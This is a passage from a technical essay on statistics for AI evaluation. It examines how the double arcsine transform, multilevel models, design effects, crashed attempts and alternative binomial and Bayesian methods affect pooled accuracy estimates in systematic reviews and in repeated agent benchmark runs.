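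Two reviews of older kinds of classifier handle this with a three-level model. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, by Elena Rohde and colleagues, pools 195 accuracies from 20 studies of programs that sort Twitter posts by sentiment, such as positive or negative. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, by Jonas Klingwort and colleagues, pools 86 accuracies from 20 studies of programs that classify satellite and aerial images. Each accuracy comes from one test of a classifier.

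The model splits the transformed accuracy of trial i in study j into four parts:

$$\theta_{ij}=\mu+\xi_j+\zeta_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here μ is the overall average, ξⱼ is how much study j differs from it, ζᵢⱼ is how much the trial differs from the rest of its study, and εᵢⱼ is sampling error. The last three are normally distributed with mean zero. The analyst estimates the between-study variance of ξ and the within-study variance of ζ. The variance of ε is the usual 1/(4n+2).

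Two trials in the same study share the same ξⱼ, so their results are correlated. In the remote-sensing review, the variance is 0.0173 between studies and 0.0099 within them, which makes the correlation about 0.64. If sampling error is negligible, the average of m trials from one study has a variance of

$$0.0173+\frac{0.0099}{m}.$$

One study, on detecting brick kilns in South Asia, supplied 27 of the 86 trials. Its variance is 0.0177, compared with 0.0272 for a study with a single trial, so it gets only about 1.5 times the weight of a single-trial study. If the analysis treated all 86 trials as independent, it would get 27 times the weight, and the standard error of the overall average would be 0.018 instead of 0.033.

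### What N stands for in the remote-sensing review

Klingwort and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.89 (0.85 to 0.93). The figure in their abstract, 0.90 (0.86 to 0.92), comes from a second model that adjusts for the share of the most common class.

To convert the average back, they set N to one over the variance of μ, which is 913. Their angles include the ½, so the inverse-variance convention should have given a quarter of that, or 228. The mistake barely changes the pooled accuracy, which is 89.4% with N = 913, 89.5% with N = 228 and 89.35% with sine squared.

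The 913 comes almost entirely from differences between and within the 20 studies, so it would hardly change if every test set were ten times as large. Neither value of N reflects how much data the studies had. Their average sampling variance is about 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a test set of roughly 25 million pixels or objects.

The transform's main advantage, a stable sampling variance, therefore doesn't help here. Klingwort and colleagues chose it partly because it brought the accuracies closer to a normal distribution than the alternatives did. They also cite Doi and Xu's defence of the method as having settled the controversy. The sentiment review used the same test of normality. It cites the 2019 article by Schwarzer and colleagues, among others, in support of the transform, although that article warns against it.

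The sentiment review's average accuracy was 0.80 (0.75 to 0.85). The review refers to the inverse-variance convention for N. The width of the interval implies an N of about 280 on the right scale or 1,100 on the wrong one. Converting with sine squared instead would lower the estimate by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

The variation between data sets is far larger. A prediction interval measures this variation by giving the range that should contain the true accuracy for a new, similar data set 95% of the time. The calculation adds the variances between and within studies to the squared standard error of μ. Dashti and colleagues published such an interval, and the variances in the other two reviews are enough to calculate one for each.

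| Review | Pooled accuracy (95% interval) | Change with sine squared | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental questions | 63.7% (60.3% to 67.1%) | at most −1.7 points | 30% to 92% |
| Sentiment | 80% (75% to 85%) | at most −0.1 points | 47% to 99% |
| Remote sensing | 89% (85% to 93%) | −0.05 points | 60% to 100% |

The pooled accuracy of 89% is little help on its own in choosing a satellite-image classifier, and the task's class balance is a better guide. If 90% of an area is forest, guessing each class in proportion to its frequency is right 82% of the time. Klingwort and colleagues found that the share of the most common class explained 61% of the variance between studies. Their regression predicts an accuracy of about 74% at the lowest share, 14%, and about 97% at the highest, 99.5%.

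### A typical accuracy or an average one

When true accuracies vary this much, the choice of transform matters more than the choice of N. In *Meta-analysis of AI posture recognition for work-related musculoskeletal disorders prevention*, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2026) pooled the same results in three ways. They reviewed 26 studies of systems that monitor people at work and classify postures that could injure them, and 21 of these studies reported a total of 241 accuracy values. They converted the double arcsine result back with sine squared, which does not use N.

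| Scale for pooling | Pooled accuracy (95% interval) | Average true accuracy implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 84.5% (82.6% to 86.3%) | 84.5% |
| Double arcsine | 86.9% (85.1% to 88.6%) | 84.0% |
| Logit | 89.5% (87.8% to 91.1%) | 84.1% |

The untransformed and logit intervals don't even overlap, although the data are identical. The last column, which is a new calculation from the published estimates, suggests why. If the true angles follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², their squared sines have an average of

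$$\frac{1-e^{-2\tau^2}\cos 2\mu}{2}.$$

Converting μ alone back to a probability gives the median accuracy across systems. The average is lower than the median when most systems are very accurate and a few are poor. The logit stretches the top of the scale more than the arcsine does, so it gives a higher median but almost the same average. The three methods give fairly similar descriptions of the systems and differ mainly in which summary they report.

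The remote-sensing result has the same ambiguity. Its 89% is the accuracy of a typical trial, and the corresponding average is 87%. This two-point difference is many times larger than any the choice of N could cause. Neither figure is wrong, so a report should state which one it gives.

Gorce and Jacquier-Bret preferred the logit because it brought the values closest to a normal distribution and left fewer outliers. This is a reasonable argument for data like theirs, where sampling error is tiny compared with the differences between systems. It doesn't show that the logit is better for small runs with perfect scores, where the logit needs an added constant. Their intervals are also likely to be too narrow, because their model treats the 241 accuracies as independent. Some of their logit results for subgroups look wrong too, since the combined accuracy of 89.5% is higher than the accuracies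 for both deep learning (89.3%) and other machine learning (76.9%).

### Who uses the transform

The double arcsine is used in AI evaluation mainly because medical researchers and statisticians brought it with them. Four of the five analyses above that used it are reviews of other people's published tests. Giuliani and colleagues used it for their own test, but treated each article as if it were a separate study.

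Reviews of AI systems often use the logit instead. Abdulmajeed and colleagues call the logit and the double arcsine the two most common transforms for prevalence data, and AI reviews use both. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* used the logit to pool chatbots' scores in biomedical subjects, and *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* used it for classifiers that detect signs of depression in language. In late October 2026, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret used the logit in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson’s Disease Detection*, a review of 30 studies, citing their own comparison as the reason. An earlier review, *Artificial intelligence in fracture detection with different image modalities and data types*, used the logit in its main analysis and repeated the analysis with the double arcsine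 as a check.

AI developers don't appear to use the double arcsine transform. Searches of the web and of preprints found no system card (the safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a model) or benchmark report that pools results this way. A search could miss a method that a developer names only in an appendix, but the transform is not standard practice.

Developers also need the transform less than reviewers do. A reviewer usually has only a pass rate and a number of questions from each publication, while a developer has the result for every question and can calculate a standard error directly. Anthropic recommends this calculation, although the resulting intervals have the weaknesses of raw pass rates when a run has few questions or a nearly perfect score.

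Guidance from NIST, the US federal standards institute, focuses on the statistical model used to calculate the interval. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST warns that common benchmark analyses can rest on unstated assumptions and mix up different meanings of performance. It proposes using a statistical model that makes the assumptions explicit.

Some researchers who run their own tests already work this way. *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma* tested five chatbots repeatedly on 60 questions over 30 days and compared their accuracy with a binomial mixed model. The model includes random effects for question and day, which allow difficulty to vary between questions and accuracy to vary between days. The arcsine appears only in the effect sizes, which use Cohen's h. This is twice the difference between the single arcsine transforms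 of two proportions, and it needs no back-transformation.

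## Repeated agent runs on a small set of tasks

Agent evaluations often consist of a few attempts on each of a few tasks, partly because a single attempt can take hours. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage servers and networks, has 12 tasks with three attempts on each. *Bank-World* (2026) has 25 banking tasks with eight attempts on each. Agents tend to pass every attempt on some tasks and fail every attempt on others. The double arcsine transform looks most appealing for these tasks, because their raw pass rates have an estimated variance of zero and their logits are infinite.

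Suppose an agent makes five attempts on each of ten tasks. It passes all five attempts on eight tasks and fails all five on the other two. That is 40 passes in 50 attempts, a mean pass rate of 80%.

### Seeds, tasks and evaluation sets

The 50 results form a grid with one row per task and one column per run, and an analyst can pool either the columns or the rows.

Pooling the columns combines five runs that differ only in their random seed. Each run passed 8 of the same 10 tasks, so all five have an angle of 1.076, and Miller's formula with N = 10 converts the mean back to exactly 80%. Pooling the rows combines ten tasks with five attempts each, and the formula with N = 5 gives 87.3%. Both calculations use the same results, and N is unambiguous in each, but the estimates differ by more than seven percentage points.

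| What the analyst pools | How the counts differ | Attempts per count | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | By chance | Equal | The interval ignores how much tasks vary |
| Tasks | In difficulty | Usually equal | Averaging angles biases the estimate |
| Evaluation sets | In difficulty and size | Unequal | No single N fits, and the order of two sets can reverse |

For evaluation sets, using the harmonic mean turned a 10% pass rate on every set into 8.9%. Sets usually differ in difficulty too, so averaging angles adds a further bias.

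The word "seed" can also refer to training. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents faster, reports models trained with three different seeds, each evaluated three times per task. The paper points out that three attempts by one trained model are not three training runs. Pooling those attempts therefore gives no information about how a retrained model would score.

### The ten tasks in full

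A task with five passes in five attempts has the fractions 5/6 and 6/6. The arcsines of their square roots are 1.150 and 1.571, which average 1.361. For a task with no passes, the fractions are 0/6 and 1/6, the arcsines are 0 and 0.421, and the average is 0.210. Every task has a variance of 1/22, so the weights are equal and the pooled angle is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{8\times1.3605+2\times0.2103}{10}=1.1305.$$

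The sine of twice this angle is 0.7711, and the cosine is negative. The term containing N in Miller's formula is (0.7711 − 1.2968)/5, or −0.1051. Adding it to the sine gives 0.6660 for the inner bracket. One minus the square of 0.6660 is 0.5564, and the square root of that is 0.7459. Because the cosine is negative, the formula adds 0.7459 to 1 and halves the sum, which gives 87.3%.

Each task has the same number of attempts, so a random-effects model weights the tasks equally, as does a model that assumes they share one true pass rate. Both models therefore give this same estimate, but the random-effects model widens the interval from 74%–97% to 55%–100%. The tasks clearly don't share one true pass rate, since their weighted squared distances from the pooled angle sum to 46.6, when chance alone would give about 9.

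The single arcsine does worse. Its eight angles of 1.571 and two angles of 0 have a mean of 1.257, which converts to 90.5%. That conversion doesn't use N, so a poor choice of N can't explain the error.

The inverse-variance convention, which turned ten perfect runs into 96.4%, gives a closer estimate under the common-effect model, 82.4%, but only because the error from its oversized N partly cancels the error from averaging angles. With 50 attempts per task and the same pattern of results, the error from N is smaller, and the estimate rises to 87.9%.

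### A mean on a curved scale

With N = 5, Miller's inverse is exact for every task here. It converts 1.361 back to 100% and 0.210 back to 0%. Converting each angle first and then averaging would give 80%. Averaging the angles first causes the error because the relation between angle and pass rate is not linear.

The curve that converts the mean angle back to a pass rate is flat near its ends and steep in the middle. Two failed tasks out of ten move the mean angle one fifth of the way from its top value to its bottom one. That first fifth lowers the pooled rate by only 12.7 percentage points, while the middle fifth would lower it by 27. The effect of a failed task therefore depends on the results of the other tasks, and the pooled rate is pushed away from 50%, toward the result that most tasks share.

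| Tasks passed every time | Mean pass rate | Double arcsine, N = 5 | Single arcsine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 76.2% | 79.4% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 87.3% | 90.5% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table is mirrored below 50%, so an agent that passes two of the ten tasks gets 12.7% instead of 20%. This makes the gap between a strong agent and a weak one look wider than it is.

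More attempts per task make the bias larger, because the double arcsine approaches the single arcsine. The pooled rate rises from 87.3% with five attempts to 88.6% with fifty and eventually to 90.5%. Adding more tasks with the same mix of results doesn't reduce the bias, since the mean angle stays the same while the interval around it narrows.

If the tasks' pass rates vary less, the bias is much smaller. For the single arcsine, expanding the curve around the mean gives

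$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(2p-1)\,s^2}{4p(1-p)},$$

where p is the mean pass rate and s is the standard deviation of the tasks' pass rates. This works only when the pass rates are close together and not too near 0 or 1. With a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the bias is about one point.

The median task here has a pass rate of 100%, so 87.3% is not the pass rate of a typical task. The back-transformed mean would be the median if the true angles followed a normal distribution, but these tasks form two clumps at opposite ends of the scale. For the same reason, averaging the pass rates over a fitted normal distribution, which worked for the posture-recognition systems, overcorrects here and gives about 72%.

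The simple mean of the tasks' pass rates avoids these problems. Raw pass rates pool badly because their estimated variances distort the weights, but tasks with equal numbers of attempts need no weights. The transform is therefore unnecessary, at least for the estimate.

### How often real agents are all or nothing

The ten tasks are an extreme case, since no task has a mixed result. Several benchmarks show how close real data come to this extreme by reporting how many tasks an agent passed every time, sometimes or never. Besides *Bank-World*, they include *CWE-bench* (2026) on repairing security flaws, *ORAgentBench* (2026) on operations research, and *AgentLens* (2026) on coding agents.

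| Agent and benchmark | Tasks | Attempts on each | Always passed | Mixed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, *CWE-bench* | 250 | 4 | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, *CWE-bench* | 250 | 4 | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *ORAgentBench* | 107 | 3 | 14 | 33 | 60 |
| GLM-5.1, *AgentLens* | 32 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Opus, *Bank-World* | 25 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

GPT-6 Astra gave the same result on all four attempts for 82% of its tasks, while GLM-5.1 gave the same result on all five attempts for only half of its tasks. *AgentLens* chose GLM-5.1 expecting a mid-range model to be inconsistent, so GLM-5.1 probably isn't representative.

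These counts allow a rough estimate of the bias, assuming that the agents passed half of their attempts on the mixed tasks. GPT-6 Astra's mean pass rate would then be 64%, and the double arcsine would give 68.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would be 28.5%, and the double arcsine would give 22.1%. The four leading agents on *CWE-bench* are within three points of one another on a single attempt, so a bias of almost five points is larger than the differences between them. But it would affect all four similarly, so it probably wouldn't change their order much.

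### Fifty attempts are not fifty trials

If the agent in the ten-task example had the same 80% chance of passing on every attempt, it would get five identical results on a given task about a third of the time. The probability of this happening on all ten tasks is about 1 in 70,000. The results clearly depend on how hard each task is for that agent, so the fifth attempt at a task adds little information beyond the first four.

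To work out the real uncertainty, let each of T tasks have its own true pass rate pᵢ, drawn from a population of possible tasks whose pass rates have mean μ and between-task variance σ_b². An agent attempts each task n times, and the attempts are independent once pᵢ is fixed.

The observed pass rate on task i then varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/n. Averaging over tasks gives σ_w²/n, where σ_w² is the average of p(1−p), or the within-task variance. Because pᵢ itself varies from task to task, the total variance of one task's observed pass rate is σ_b² + σ_w²/n. The mean over T independent tasks has a variance T times smaller:

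$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right).$$

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. Extra tasks shrink both.

Evan Miller of Anthropic (not J. J. Miller, who derived the inverse transform) applied this textbook result to language model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In his example, true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against calculating a single standard error from all the pooled answers, because answers to the same question are not independent.

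For pass/fail results, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to μ(1−μ), so the formula can also take the form

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{Tn}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr],\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

The fraction before the bracket is the variance for Tn independent attempts. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which that variance is too small. It depends on ρ, the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when every task is equally hard and 1 when each task is either always passed or always failed. In the ten-task example, the estimate of ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5, so the 50 attempts give only as much information as 10 independent ones. The exact interval therefore widens from 66% to 90% (40 passes in 50) to 44% to 97% (8 passes in 10).

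The double arcsine transform doesn't correct this. Under the common-effect model, its standard error depends only on the numbers of attempts, and is almost the same whether the analyst pools five runs of ten attempts (0.069) or ten tasks of five attempts (0.067). The interval for the five runs is 67% to 91%, nearly the same as the exact interval for 50 independent attempts. A random-effects model can't widen it, because the five runs have identical results and so τ² is zero.

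With so few tasks, the usual normal interval around the raw mean can extend past 100% even when the standard error is correct. The standard deviation of the ten pass rates gives a standard error of 13 points, so the interval runs from 54% to 106%. Bowyer and colleagues described this problem for small benchmarks.

### Two questions, two intervals

Whether the interval should include σ_b² depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the tasks in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. The tasks are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so its interval uses only σ_w²/(Tn). The interval for generalized accuracy uses both terms.

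An interval that treats all attempts as independent is wrong both for estimating performance on new problems and for estimating it on the same problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed this by testing 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The usual pooled interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the same 99. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

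Zhou and colleagues estimate that even unlimited repeat runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. They used a low sampling temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words) and caution that the figures could differ at higher temperatures.

*L2-Bench*, from July 2026, uses Miller's decomposition for its 1,000 tasks, with three runs each. Differences between tasks account for 85% to 92% of the variance of a model's overall score. Treating the 3,000 results as independent would make the intervals about 1.5 to 1.6 times too narrow. The benchmark may count a third of the within-task variance twice, because it defines the between-task part as the variance of the tasks' mean scores, which already includes that third. If so, the published standard errors are 4% to 8% too large, a much smaller error and a cautious one. The benchmark's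 scores are weighted rubric scores instead of passes and failures, so the double arcsine wouldn't suit them.

The pooled formula still appears alongside the correct one. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) made 64 attempts on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They found intraclass correlations from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on easier ones. They separate variance between questions from variance between attempts on the same question, and recommend spending a fixed budget on more questions instead of more attempts. But the standard error they recommend for confidence intervals divides by the total number of attempts. With 64 attempts per question and the correlations they measured, such an interval would be 4.5 to 7 times too narrow when used to generalize to new questions.

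Readers often have only a model's overall pass rate, without results for each task. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bound the uncertainty in that rate. Its benchmark has 60 software engineering tasks with three attempts on each. At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% interval is ±7.3 points if ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same task, is 0 and ±12.7 points if ρ is 1, so the correct margin lies between the two. Of the 171 pairs of models on the leaderboard, 78 differ by more than the wider bound allows for.

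The wider bound still assumes the 60 tasks are independent, although they come from only 25 code repositories. An agent that misunderstands one repository may fail several of its tasks. Miller measured a similar effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error.

### Variation between runs of the same tasks

Pooling over seeds is the safest use of the transform for the estimate itself. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected suitable data by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They tested three models with two kinds of agent software at two temperature settings, making 60,000 attempts in total. An agent's pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, with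 a standard deviation across runs of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

One of these agents, DeepSWE-preview, had a mean pass rate of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging ten such runs on the double arcsine scale would change the mean by about 0.01 percentage points, because the runs are large, equal in size and have similar pass rates.

The binomial formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs of 500 attempts, but the observed figure is 1.5. The runs vary less than predicted because they share the same tasks, and a task that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the others. Comparing the two figures suggests that about half of the variance in a single run's score is due to chance and the rest to differences between tasks. The double arcsine's common-effect interval for all ten runs would then be about 1.4 times too wide for these 500 tasks and 2.3 times too narrow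 for new tasks.

Runs still vary at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs gave identical reasoning for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then phrased the next step differently and searched different parts of the code, and only one succeeded. Lowering the temperature also cut DeepSWE-preview's pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4% with the simpler agent software, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, partly because it can change what an evaluation measures.

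Two runs are enough to estimate the within-task variance σ_w², because two attempts at a task with pass probability p disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is twice the variance. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature 0, so σ_w² is about 0.058. Pass rates changed most on small groups of tasks, and one project's rate fell from 30% to 0%.

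Weaker models can vary more from run to run. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software failures, reports scores of 62%, 69% and 76% for three runs of the same coding agent with the model Luna. Luna had mixed results on 32% to 36% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for a stronger model, Sol. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical level of variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

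### Crashed and timed-out attempts

Even if every task starts with the same number of attempts, some attempts may be cut short when a container runs out of memory, a connection fails or the agent exceeds its time limit. If the evaluators drop those attempts, n differs between tasks and the plug-in sample size becomes a problem again.

Suppose the two failed tasks in the ten-task example each lose three attempts to crashes, so each has 0 passes in 2 attempts. The mean of the ten pass rates is still 80%, but the total is now 40 passes in 44 attempts, or 90.9%, because the failed tasks contribute fewer attempts. The double arcsine method adds further error. Each failed task's weight falls from 22 to 10, and the harmonic mean N falls to 3.85. The pooled rate becomes 97.5% under the common-effect model and 95.0% under the random-effects model.

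In practice, crashes can fall mainly on hard tasks. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, lists 36 trials that stopped before grading, 33 of them in its heavy tier. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces some crashes to memory limits. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under strict limits and 0.5% without limits, where the pass rate was six points higher. Most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. If all the crashed attempts would have failed, dropping that 5.8% would raise a pass rate of 50% to 53%.

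Benchmarks differ in how they handle attempts that crash, time out or end without a score. *SkillsBench* (2026) counts attempts without a score, 0.8% of its trials, as failures. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, excludes infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of all trials, from its breakdown of outcomes. It keeps attempts that timed out and grades whatever the agent had produced, and 11.8% of those pass. Heiner and colleagues rerun attempts that crash or time out, and leave them out if no rerun gives a valid grade. One model's published pass rate of 14.1% doesn't match any whole number of passes out of 180, so it must have had fewer attempts than the others.

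The protocol in *ThunderSync* avoids most of these difficulties. It repeats an attempt only after an infrastructure fault, on the same task and with the same seed, and counts mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. If a task stays unavailable, the evaluation remains incomplete, and evaluators can't drop the task to improve the score. *InfraBench* adds a rule that an attempt scores zero if the agent breaks its own test environment so badly that no grader can run. Rules like these keep the number of attempts equal across tasks, so N is clear again, but the ten tasks would still pool to 87.3%.

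## The same counts analysed by other methods

Critics of the double arcsine recommend several replacements. Two earlier examples are a hard test for all of them, because methods that work well on ordinary counts can fail when no data set or task has a mix of successes and failures. In the hip-surgery review, all 69 of ChatGPT's answers across four data sets were safe, and the published interval started too high, at 97.1%. In the other example, an agent attempted ten tasks five times each. It passed eight tasks every time and never passed the other two, and the transform turned its mean pass rate of 80% into 87.3%.

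### The single arcsine

The single arcsine is the smallest change, since squaring the sine of its pooled angle gives a proportion without needing an N. Schwarzer and colleagues consider it the best of the methods that transform proportions before pooling them. In *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026) chose it over the double arcsine because their 228 samples varied in size. They estimated that 29.9% of young researchers (26.1% to 33.9%) had elevated psychological distress. Either arcsine would probably work at a rate like that, since Miller's formula and sine squared differ by about 0.2 percentage points even with an N of 100.

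For the 69 safe answers, all four data sets have the same angle, π/2 or 1.571. Their weights are 4n, which sum to 276, so the standard error is 1/√276, or 0.0602. The lower limit is 1.453, which converts to 98.6%.

The single arcsine interval is even narrower than the double arcsine's. For a perfect run of n answers, its upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.96/n, roughly a quarter of the exact interval's limit. A chatbot with a true safe-answer rate of 98.6%, the interval's lower limit for 69 questions, would answer all 69 safely about 38% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

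The upper limit, 1.689, is past π/2, the end of the scale, where the sine starts to fall again. Without clipping, it would also convert to 98.6%, and the estimate of 100% would lie outside its own interval. Warton and Hui (2011) found the same problem with data on damaged leaves in *The arcsine is asinine*. Their fitted line rose steadily with the time a leaf took to expand, but when converted back, it predicted the same loss of leaf area, 0.42%, at 5.35 days and at 19 days.

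Switching the double arcsine to the inverse-variance convention gives 98.6% (95.3% to 100%). N is 71, and a sample of that size would contain about one failure, so the rule gives the sine-squared estimate and sets the upper limit to 100%. The lower limit is close to the exact one, 94.8%, but only because two errors partly cancel. The normal approximation makes the interval too short, and the oversized N moves it down. The estimate is also below the observed rate in every data set.

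For the ten tasks, the single arcsine transform gives a pooled pass rate of 90.5%. Its common-effect interval is 80.9% to 96.9%, which excludes the tasks' mean pass rate. A random-effects model widens the interval to 56% to 100% but leaves the estimate unchanged.

### Logistic regression and the binomial mixed model

Logistic regression treats each count as binomial and models the logit of the true pass rate, so it doesn't need transformed pass rates or their variances. If all runs share one rate, the model has a single parameter, β₀, and the best estimate of that rate is total passes divided by total attempts. Nyaga and Arbyn (2024), in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, show that each run's weight is then proportional to its number of attempts. They want analysts to abandon methods based on the normal approximation.

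With 69 passes in 69 attempts, the log-likelihood is 69 × ln p. It keeps rising as p approaches 1, where the logit is infinite, so the intercept β₀ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Software stops at some large value and prints a standard error that can be in the thousands. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the logit scale, then converting back to a probability, gives an interval from about 0% to 100%. The same calculation done directly on the probability scale gives an interval of zero width, as Nyaga and Arbyn point out.

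A likelihood-ratio interval avoids both absurd results. It keeps every rate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, so the lower limit satisfies 69 × ln p = −1.92. This gives 97.3%, which is no better than the double arcsine's limit. Anyone who fits this model to a perfect score still needs the exact interval, which Nyaga and Arbyn's Stata command, metapreg, can calculate from the total count.

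The binomial mixed model lets the true rates differ. For task i, it assumes

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_i)=\beta_0+\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

The same likelihood calculation for the 69 answers now gives a lower limit of 62%. The limit is this low because four perfect data sets can't rule out a population in which a share μ of data sets are always safe and the rest never are, however implausible that is for ChatGPT. The chance that four data sets from such a population are all perfect is μ⁴, and its logarithm stays within 1.92 of the maximum until μ falls to 62%. The limit of 94.8% assumes that all 69 answers share one rate, and only knowledge of the studies can justify that assumption.

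For the ten tasks, the difficulty is what the model's main output means. Converting β₀ back gives the pass rate of a task with δ = 0, which is the median task. The mean pass rate is an average over all tasks:

$$\bar p=\int \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\beta_0+\delta)\,f(\delta;\tau^2)\,d\delta,$$

where f is the normal density of the random effect. Because the logit curve flattens near 100%, the mean is below the median when β₀ is positive, and the gap grows with τ. Each row below describes a population of tasks with a mean pass rate of 80%.

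| Spread between tasks (τ, in logits) | Pass rate of the median task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

An evaluator who reports the converted β₀ as the average pass rate could therefore overstate that average by more than the double arcsine did. Schwarzer and colleagues converted the central value directly for the Nepal surveys, which was harmless because the estimated spread was zero. In one of Nyaga and Arbyn's examples, which pooled seven studies of a cervical treatment, τ² was 0.49 and the median and mean were close.

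None of the ten tasks has a mixed result, so a larger τ always fits better, and β₀ and τ both grow without limit. The converted β₀ tends to 100%, while the average over the random effect tends to 80%, with a likelihood-ratio interval from 50% to 96%. Software may report a failure to converge or print whatever central value it had reached when it stopped. One task with a mixed result would make the estimates finite.

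Averaging over a fitted normal distribution failed on the arcsine scale, where it gave 72% for these tasks. It works on the logit scale because that scale is unbounded, so a wide enough normal distribution can put nearly every task close to 0% or 100%.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model describes the spread between tasks on the probability scale. Each task's true pass rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which lies between 0 and 1 and can have one peak, be flat or pile up at both ends. Its mean and the correlation between two attempts at the same task are

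$$\mu=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

The beta-binomial mean is μ = a/(a + b), so there is no need to average over a random effect. For the ten tasks, a and b shrink toward zero while μ stays at 80%, and the within-task correlation ρ approaches 1. The likelihood becomes μ⁸(1−μ)², the same as for eight passes in ten single attempts, and the interval is again 50% to 96%.

Nyaga and Arbyn require a and b to be at least 1, which keeps the distribution from piling up at the ends and helps identify the mean. That is reasonable for cure rates, which usually cluster around one value, but pass rates on agent tasks often don't. With the restriction, the best-fitting mean for the ten tasks falls to about 74%, because the model can no longer fit tasks that the agent always passes or always fails.

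The beta-binomial model has the same problem with the 69 safe answers as the mixed model. Its estimate is on the boundary at 100%, and the lower likelihood-ratio limit is 62% if the data sets are allowed to differ.

### Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis adds a prior distribution, which keeps the estimates finite. If one rate applies to all 69 answers and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the posterior distribution is Beta(70, 1). Its mean is 98.6%, and its 95% interval runs from 94.9%, which is 0.025 to the power of 1/70, to 99.96%. The lower limit nearly matches the one from the exact method, and the calculation takes one line of code.

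Bowyer and colleagues extend the idea to questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. Their model is a beta-binomial with priors:

$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,1),\quad d\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1),\quad \theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta)\bigr).$$

Here θ is the overall pass rate, θₜ is the rate in cluster t, and a small d means clusters differ widely. Fitting the model involves drawing many pairs of θ and d from the priors, weighting each pair by how well it predicts the counts, and resampling according to those weights.

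If each of the ten tasks is a cluster, numerical integration of this model gives a mean pass rate of 77%, with an interval from 51% to 95%. The estimate is a little below 80% because the uniform prior pulls it toward 50%. The interval stays between 0% and 100% and accounts for differences between tasks.

If the four sets of safety ratings are the clusters, the same model gives about 90% (61% to 99.8%). This result comes from the prior on d. At the prior's mean of 1, two answers from the same data set have a correlation of 0.5, so the 69 answers carry only about as much information as seven or eight independent ones. Variation this strong is plausible for agent tasks but arguably too pessimistic for a chatbot's answers to common patient questions. Four perfect data sets give almost no information about d, so an analyst who uses this model should state the prior and try others.

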